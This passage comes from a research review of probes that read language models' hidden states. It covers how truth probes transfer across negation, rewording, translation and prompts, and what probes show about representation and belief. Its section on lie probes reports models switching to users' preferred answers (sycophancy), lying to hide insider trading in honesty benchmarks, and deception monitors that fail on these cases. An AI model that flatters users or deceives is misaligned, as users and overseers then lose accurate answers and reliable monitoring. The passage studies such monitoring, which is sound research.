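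Whether probes keep working also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5. Probes succeeded on none of the topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on four in both the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on five in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Using linear or nonlinear probes made little difference in the more capable models.

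Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. That may be true, but they tested only one layer per model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they used layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two components to be equally strong. A probe on a later layer might have succeeded on all six topics. An AUC threshold of 0.5 is also very low, since a probe that scored 0.55 would pass but be of little practical use.

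Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested probes on only negated statements. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, these probes did as well as probes trained and tested on the original statements. This supports the view that negation changes the direction rather than removing the information.

### Typos, unusual word order and translation

The same researchers found that other changes do make true and false statements harder to separate. They tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo families on four sets of statements and questions. They altered each set by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), or having a translation model turn the text into French or Spanish. They trained a new probe for every altered version, which tested whether the information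 was still there but not whether a probe trained on the original wording still worked.

To put all these changes on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unusual each altered text was to the model. Their measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. In a check using OLMo, whose training data is public, altered statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69).

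On simple true and false statements, linear and nonlinear probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as typos or changes in punctuation or word order made the text more unusual. It also fell on three harder question sets and in most of the other models. The decline was steepest in the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

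The paper doesn't make clear how steep the declines are. It reports standardised slopes, which for a single predictor equal the correlation and so cannot go below −1. But the slopes it gives are −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter model and −1.76 for the smaller Llama on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, so the researchers must have scaled the values differently. Elsewhere in the paper, the slope for the same model, type of probe and benchmark is −0.53. The results are good evidence that AUC falls, but weak evidence about how much faster it falls in one model than in another.

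Some of the decline is also unavoidable. If a typo turns "Iran" into "Iraq", the statement changes meaning, and if it turns a name into nonsense, even a person may be unable to judge the statement. The researchers asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, and those answers became less reliable too. Comparing the models' judgments with people's on the same damaged text would show how much of the loss comes from the model.

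The failure on translations is more surprising, because the AUC fell clearly even though the French and Spanish versions were no more unusual to the model than the English originals. This seems to conflict with the finding that translations match well in the middle layers, but those matches may partly reflect topic, which doesn't distinguish a true statement about Paris from a false one. The method may also have contributed, since Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although the best layer for French may be different. Machine translation can also introduce errors.

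Probe performance dropped only slightly on sociology and marketing questions, but on high-school world history it started high and fell sharply. Performance did not hold up better in subjects whose original questions were less unusual. The probes also declined at a similar rate on questions that the model answered correctly, so a model can answer the standard question correctly even if its hidden states separate true from false less well after small changes to the question.

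These changes don't include natural paraphrases, such as "France is home to the city of Paris". Haller and colleagues say it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unusual enough for their test. An ordinary paraphrase is usually less odd than Yoda's word order, so we expect a smaller drop in probe performance, but their data cannot confirm this.

### Does the surrounding prompt matter?

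A probe can fail even when the statement stays the same, because the hidden states also depend on the text before it. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe directions for the two formats were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on plain statements lost a lot of accuracy on the question format at certain layers, though probes for arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52", lost less.

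The two formats end in different tokens, and that alone could have caused the change. To check, the researchers replaced the final colon with a full stop and got consistent results in the layers where truth is readable. They also tried several differently worded instructions and got very similar probe directions, so the presence of an instruction mattered much more than its phrasing.

An instruction can even help a probe transfer between tasks, if the prompts include it during both training and testing. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts without an instruction and 1.0 with one. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. Asking the model to judge correctness may lead it to represent the verdict more uniformly across different kinds of statement.

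In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested whether a relevant instruction makes the hidden states more informative. They put 25 texts before or around each example, including "Check for toxicity:", instructions for other tasks and strings of random words. For each version, they trained new linear probes on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for tasks such as recognising toxic comments, positive film reviews and news topics.

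Relevant instructions gave no consistent advantage. For toxic comments and film reviews, BERT generally improved with any added text, even random words, while GPT-2 consistently got worse. For news topics, even the relevant instruction gave BERT no significant gain.

Part of this difference may arise because the researchers made sentence vectors by averaging the hidden states of all tokens, including those of the added text. In GPT-2, words placed before a comment have the same hidden states whatever the comment is, so they dilute the average, especially for short comments. In BERT, the hidden states of the added tokens can include information from the comment. If dilution is the cause, the loss in GPT-2 should shrink when later tokens get more weight. For toxic comments, it shrank slightly on Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's second measure, which scores how well the vectors cluster by label.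 With random words added, the score fell from 95.44 to 94.78 for a plain average and from 95.49 to 94.96 for a weighted one.

All three models are old and small, and none was trained to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 was, which could be one reason an instruction had a clearer effect there.

### Probes for lying

A probe used to monitor a model for deception must respond to lies whatever their topic or style. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far truth probes meet this requirement. They trained linear probes on the average token vector at layer 33 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Llama 3.3. The training statements covered five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

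Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and worked well on the other four. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" share little vocabulary, so this transfer is good evidence that the probes do not depend on particular words. The probes also transferred to most of the earlier honesty benchmarks, in which the model lies to reach a goal, for example by hiding insider trading.

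The probes failed on two new sets that separate truth from other cues. One set contains sycophantic answers. The model first answered a science or maths question without context, then answered it again after reading that a user with relevant expertise preferred a certain answer. The researchers paired each case in which the model switched to the user's answer with one in which it kept its own. Both cases had the same question and user description, so the probes could hardly use topic or style to distinguish them. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUC of only about 0.55.

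Ying and colleagues treat the switched answers as lies, but some may not be. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, a model could reasonably treat that as evidence for A and switch. In that case a good truth probe should not flag the new answer as a lie, and the low score would partly reflect incorrect labels.

In the other set, true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers count the *true* statements as lies. A probe that tracked factual truth regardless of the prompt would have an AUC near 0 on these reversed labels, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUC near 1. The AUC was about 0.55, which fits neither. The instruction seems to disrupt the signal the probe reads rather than reverse it.

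Post-training may contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after further training, even if the wording of the inputs stays the same.

### Can we predict transfer from the probes' directions?

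If two probes point the same way, we would expect each to work on the other's data. But Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probe directions a and b was a mediocre guide, explaining 56% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets. A version that accounts for how the hidden states vary explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Suppose their variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along each of the other two, and the probes are a = (1, 3, 0) and b = (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 1/10 = 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. The adjusted value is 100/109 = 0.92, because the outputs of both probes depend mainly on the direction in which the data vary most.

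The adjusted cosine is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If b works almost perfectly on its own data, any probe whose scores correlate with b's will work there too, so the close fit isn't surprising. Using the adjusted cosine doesn't save any labelling either, because finding b requires labelled examples of the new kind, which we could use to test the old probe directly. But the example shows that the nearly perpendicular directions in Poulis and colleagues' prompt experiment do not by themselves prove that the probes read different information. The loss of accuracy at certain layers is better evidence that they do.

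### Word relations and analogies

Probes for relations between words are a simpler case, since synonyms are single-word paraphrases. Diera and Scherp trained probes to distinguish five kinds of word pair. In Llama 3.1, synonyms were the hardest, with a best accuracy of 0.74. The probes did better on unrelated words (0.93) and best on antonyms. In GPT-2, the best accuracy for synonyms was only 0.54, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Antonyms may be easier partly because some share a stem, as in "happy" and "unhappy".

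Each pair appeared in three short sentence patterns, such as "The word happy relates to joyful" and "Consider happy and joyful together". All three patterns were in both the training and the test data, so these scores do not show whether the probe would work on a fourth. Training on two patterns and testing on the third would be an easy check.

Analogies between stories are much harder for probes to detect, because the stories share a point and almost nothing else. In one example from McGovern and colleagues, a business owner remembers years of hardship without regret, and the matching story is about a village presenter who grows stronger with each obstacle. Their best probe scored only 0.351, and the choice of layer made little difference.

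The probe's score of 0.351 may be close to guessing. Llama models also scored about 0.35 when the researchers asked them directly to rank 20 candidate stories, and they put the better of two candidates first less than half the time, which is no better than chance. If the probe's candidate lists had a similar mix of right and wrong stories, the probe found almost nothing. The task is possible, since two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.82 when asked directly. But researchers cannot probe the hidden states of these closed models, and the low scores for small Llama models are little evidence of whether larger ones represent such analogies in a form that a probe can read.

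### Training on more than one kind of example

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe, even on sycophantic answers and statements by the "dishonest person". According to Poulis and colleagues, Junteng Liu and others found something similar in 2024. Their probes transferred poorly when trained on a single task, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

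A further experiment shows why this helps. Ying and colleagues removed the direction that the joint probe used, trained a new joint probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each worked on every kind of data. After removing four of these, they trained probes on one kind of data at a time. These probes still did well on their own kind but were close to chance on the others. The hidden states therefore contain both general directions and directions that work in only one setting. Only training in many settings pushes a probe toward the general ones.

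The joint probe was tested on new examples of the same kinds it was trained on, so we don't know how well it would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data. Because the labels are reversed after the instruction to be dishonest, the probe must also give a true statement a high score in a plain context and a low score after that instruction. A probe that does both is no longer detecting factual truth alone, which may be fine for detecting lies but not for checking facts.

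Choosing a later layer is easier than adding new kinds of training data, but it solves only some problems. It fixed the negation errors in Llama 3.1, yet probes on layer 25 still failed on harder tasks.

### Where transfer has held and where it has failed

The table shows tests in which researchers trained a probe on one kind of input and applied it unchanged to another. The first five rows report results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (Poulis and colleagues), and the last for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (Ying and colleagues).

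| Trained on | Applied to | Layer | AUC on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | Negated facts | 4 to 10 | About 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts, some negated or combined | 25 | 0.96 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | 25 | Below 0.65 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 25 | 0.57 |
| Plain facts | Negated facts | 25 | High |
| Ordinary truths | Sycophantic answers | 33 | About 0.55 |

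In the counting tasks, the model has to judge statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of five had an AUC of 0.82 on new lists of five, so the model's representations contained information about whether the statements were true, but a probe trained on lists of two did not detect it. With only two cities, the model can check two simple facts without counting. Poulis and colleagues conclude that transfer fails when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. But harder statements are also longer, and they acknowledge that length could be part of the cause.

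Joining facts with "and" or "or" is less of a problem. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, plain and negated, and found AUCs above 0.5 on combined statements for every topic at layer 12 of Llama 3.1. The combined statements repeated facts from the training data, which may have made the test easier.

Probes have transferred most reliably when the model could simply recall the fact, the probe read a middle or later layer, and the prompt format was the same in training and use. They have failed when the layer still mixed truth with negation, when an instruction or a user's opinion came before the statement, and when the model had to work out the answer in several steps. A probe that will be used in any of these three situations needs labelled examples from it for testing, and preferably for training too.

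## What does a successful probe show about what the model represents?

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain information from which a classifier can predict a property. That alone does not show that the model represents the property. The full argument has four steps:

1. A probe can predict the property from the hidden states of new examples.
2. The probe's answers stay the same when someone rewords the text.
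3. The model uses this information to produce its output.
4. The model therefore represents the property.

Each of the first three steps needs its own evidence, and philosophers disagree about what else the conclusion requires.

### What word associations can explain

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died. They described their results as evidence for "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz tested a simpler explanation, that word associations are enough to make these predictions, using probes on static word vectors for the same 39,585 places and 37,539 figures. These vectors record which words tend to occur together in a large collection of text, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. No network processes the name, so a probe that succeeds on these vectors must rely on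 word associations.

Such associations contain a surprising amount of geographic information. For example, eastern place names tend to have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western place names are closer to the names of American universities.

Barenholtz also used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that two people with the same name have different vectors. The table compares four representations on the places and figures that have an article vector. A perfect R² is 1.

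| Representation | R², latitude | R², year of death | Median error for places | Correlation within countries, latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.82 | 758 km | 0.36 |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on latitude and Llama 2's on year of death. They have an advantage because each vector is already matched to the right person or place and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Still, they show that word associations are enough for a high score. But Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors, despite the similar R². R² squares the errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong side of the world can offset better predictions for most of the others.

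R² is also a poor measure of whether a model has a detailed map. Guessing the average latitude of the places in each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude, so knowing exactly where places lie within their countries could add only 0.04. For year of death, knowing the century is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00. Barenholtz finds that most of the transformers' advantage over word vectors comes from choosing the right country or century, which richer word associations could also explain.

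Some of the advantage is harder to explain this way. Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's hidden states everything that a place's country could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude, and it was still 0.46 after Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict. The hidden states therefore contain more information about positions within countries than the original probe used, and much of this information is missing from the static vectors, at least in linear form. Training did little to make the original probe use it, because getting the country right reduces the probe's error far more.

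The transformers also did slightly better on unfamiliar periods. With a whole block of death years left out of training, Llama 2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. These scores are low, but they are a reason not to attribute the transformers' success entirely to fixed word associations. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding cannot show that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

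### What stability under rewording rules out

If a probe gives the same answer for many different wordings, its success probably does not depend on a particular word, word order or sentence pattern. But a paraphrase keeps the sentence's meaning, so testing on paraphrases cannot distinguish between two properties that both depend only on meaning.

Suppose a probe is trained to detect requests for dangerous help, but in its training data all the dangerous requests are about chemistry and all the harmless ones are about cooking or travel. Every paraphrase of a dangerous request is still about chemistry, so a probe that detects only the topic will classify them all the same way. Testing it on harmless chemistry questions would reveal the mistake, because it would label them dangerous too.

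*Word associations.* Rewording a text often leaves its general vocabulary intact. Barenholtz used short stories that a language model was told to write without naming the character's emotion or using a direct synonym. A simple classifier using averaged static word vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate", even if that word never appears.

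The same thing happened with human-written text. Barenholtz removed every Reddit comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, and the average AUC for detecting emotions fell by only about 0.01. Researchers who test a probe on paraphrases should therefore run the same test on static vectors. If a probe on the static vectors is just as accurate and stable, the paraphrase test gives no evidence that the model does more than associate words.

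Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that truth correlates with many other properties in any usable dataset. Researchers need settled facts to label statements as true or false, and settled facts also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detects widespread belief would label "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" true in every wording and every language, and be wrong each time. Testing more paraphrases cannot reveal this error. The test set needs false statements that are widely believed and true statements that are little known.

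### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Hidden states can contain information that has no effect on the output. As Barenholtz notes, several earlier papers warned that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs and observe what happens to the output.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes such tests part of a definition of representation. It has three criteria:

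- *Information*: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: a hidden state can be wrong about the property.

A probe can establish the first. The information that hidden states h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we look at the hidden state, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all sentences have the property, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's expected loss on new sentences, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. An expected loss of 0.3 bits therefore means that the hidden states carry at least 0.7 bits.

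To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes making that information harder to decode without changing anything else. If the model was using it, the output should get worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If we erase the information about singular and plural and the probabilities become 50% each, we have evidence that the model was using it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the prediction has also got worse, but the verb is still singular, so this isn't evidence that the model was using that information.

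Even the 50–50 result could have another cause. The same hidden state may also record which noun is the subject. If our change damages this information too, the model may no longer connect the verb to "man" rather than "children", and it may split its prediction for that reason. Harding recommends training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay nearly the same after the intervention, though researchers can only check the properties they think of. It also helps to compare the intervention with a random change of the same size, which Dasgupta and colleagues did not do for their subspace swaps.

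An intervention can also create a vector that the model never produces when it processes real text. Suppose a model stores the same information twice, so that two numbers in the hidden state are always equal. If we set one to 0 and leave the other at 1, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Their output may then be poor evidence of how they normally work. Inserting values from another real sentence makes such a combination less likely, but the old and new values might still never occur together naturally.

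A lack of effect can also be misleading. In the same example, the output might not change because later layers can still read the second copy. Harding's definition therefore requires the intervention to reduce how much information every plausible decoding method can recover. In practice, researchers can only approximate this requirement, by training several probes.

### When the hidden states and the answer disagree

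Interventions matter most when a probe finds the right answer but the model gives the wrong one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied such a case in five Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models had to count the word "apple" in a list that repeats it ten times. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly, the smallest Qwen and the smaller Llama answered 8, and the larger Llama answered 14. Yet linear probes on the last token of the smaller Llama predicted the number of apples with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on.

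Venkatesh then used a method called the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers, to see which number scored highest at each layer. In the three models that failed, the wrong number took the top score and kept it from 86% to 93% of the way through the layers, where a feedforward network wrote it into the hidden state. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the count correctly and that this network overwrites it.

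The high probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Venkatesh trained the probes on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeated words. Each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so a probe that detected prompt length would have scored just as well. Adding filler text of different lengths to the prompts would show whether the probes detect the number of repeated words or the prompt length.

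Venkatesh also reports an R² of −0.17 at the input layer and takes this as a sign that the count emerges during processing. But all the prompts end with the same token, so their input vectors at that position are identical. A probe trained on twelve prompts and tested on the other can therefore only predict the average of the twelve, which gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17. Attention then brings in information from the rest of the prompt, so the score would jump in the same way if the probe were detecting length rather than the count.

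The intervention does not fully support Venkatesh's conclusion either. Setting the feedforward network's output to zero in the smaller Llama never turned a wrong answer into the right one. With 9 to 11 apples the answer was still 8, and with 12 or 15 it changed from 8 to 16. Before this network acts, the leading number is 12 for nearly every list length tested from 8 to 15, so the network usually replaces one wrong answer with another.

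In the larger Llama, Venkatesh replaced the corresponding network's output with its average output for lists of different words. This network had produced 14 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples. After the change, the model answered 11, 11 and 13. The network contributes to the error, but replacing its output does not reliably restore correct counting.

Venkatesh also ran a small paraphrase test on the larger Llama, with five versions of the instruction and the same ten apples. The model answered 14 to the original version, 8 to two others, and 10, the correct answer, to the remaining two. The paper reports no probe scores for these versions. If a probe trained on one wording decoded a count of ten under all five, the count would be a stable internal state that only sometimes determines the answer. If the probe failed on the same wordings as the model, the change in wording would have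 affected the internal count as well.

Deng's experiments on sentence pairs left a similar gap. A joint-pass probe on Llama 3 recognised paraphrases well, but the model's direct answers were only slightly better than guessing. The model may determine whether the sentences match but fail to express it. Or the probe may have learned from its labelled examples to combine information that the model does not combine. The probe score alone is compatible with both explanations.

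### How do we know which property a state represents?

Even if the model uses the information, we still have to decide what the hidden state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A researcher's label for a probe does not answer that question.

The possibility of error makes it harder to tell what a state represents. Suppose a state is active for true statements and also for popular misconceptions. It could represent truth and be active for the misconceptions by mistake, or it could represent popularity without any error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must deal with this problem, which it traces to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One influential answer, associated with Ruth Millikan, is that a state represents whatever it has the function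 of indicating, and in animals evolution can provide that function.

Training could play that role in a language model, but it might not settle the example above. A model trained to predict text does better if it records what people are likely to write, and people often write popular misconceptions. Training could therefore lead it to track a claim's popularity as well as its truth.

Harding includes misrepresentation among the criteria because it can explain a model's mistakes. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the hidden state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to label the sentence as grammatical. If the label doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong.

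### When is a representation a belief?

A model could represent that a sentence is about Paris without representing the sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four requirements for a representation that works like a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about statements on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
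- *Coherence*: it stays the same when someone rewords a statement, and it respects logic and probability.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when choosing what to output.

Paraphrase tests cover only part of coherence. A probe should give the same answer for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also give "Paris is not in France" a probability of about 0.1 if it gives "Paris is in France" 0.9. The early-layer truth probes that classified true negated statements as false, and false ones as true, fail this second requirement, however well they handle paraphrases.

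Coherence is not enough for belief either. A direction that tracks what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could give consistent answers for paraphrases, negations and combined statements without showing what the model takes to be true of the real world. Herrmann and Levinstein's other requirements are meant to exclude such cases. For example, requiring accuracy on ordinary facts would rule out the Holmes direction, but not one that tracks widespread belief.

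Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model recorded truth in one direction for cities and another for numbers, it might still track the truth in some sense, but a researcher could not use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believes about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that better methods might reveal a uniform pattern that a single linear probe misses.

Use is the hardest of the four to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. A model needs true beliefs both to answer honestly and to lie effectively, but the outputs are opposite. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing the model's advice, and give a hypothetical example. If a researcher moves the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might advise someone to take a newspaper in the rain instead of an umbrella. In 2024 they wrote that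 comprehensive tests of use across tasks did not yet exist.

### The case for looser criteria

These requirements may be too strict for some purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion and objects to defining representation relative to one task. It argues that if a model represents a property, this should help explain the model's behaviour in all the tasks where the property matters. The proposal is more permissive about error than Harding's definition, but it requires a representation to explain more.

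*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models already meet many of the criteria set by several philosophical theories of representation. One family of theories requires the structure of internal states to mirror the structure of what they represent. By this standard, a map must preserve the relations between places, though it need not be perfect. Llama 2 preserves these relations quite well for countries, but the low correlations in Barenholtz's experiments suggest that it does so only roughly within countries.

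Some theories of belief require no internal representation. In decision theory, for instance, researchers can infer what people believe and want from their choices. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this works for humans but doubt that it works as well for language models, whose behaviour is more limited and which may not have stable preferences. Researchers can also inspect and change a model's hidden states far more easily than a person's brain. But people attributed beliefs successfully long before anyone could look inside a brain, so a model without a clear truth direction could still have beliefs in some sense.

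How many of the four steps we need depends on what we want to claim. To sort documents by topic, we only need a probe that predicts the topic accurately, even if the model doesn't use that information. Saying that a model knows its answer is false is a claim about the model itself, so we need evidence that the hidden state tracks truth and not just popularity, and that changing the state changes what the model does.
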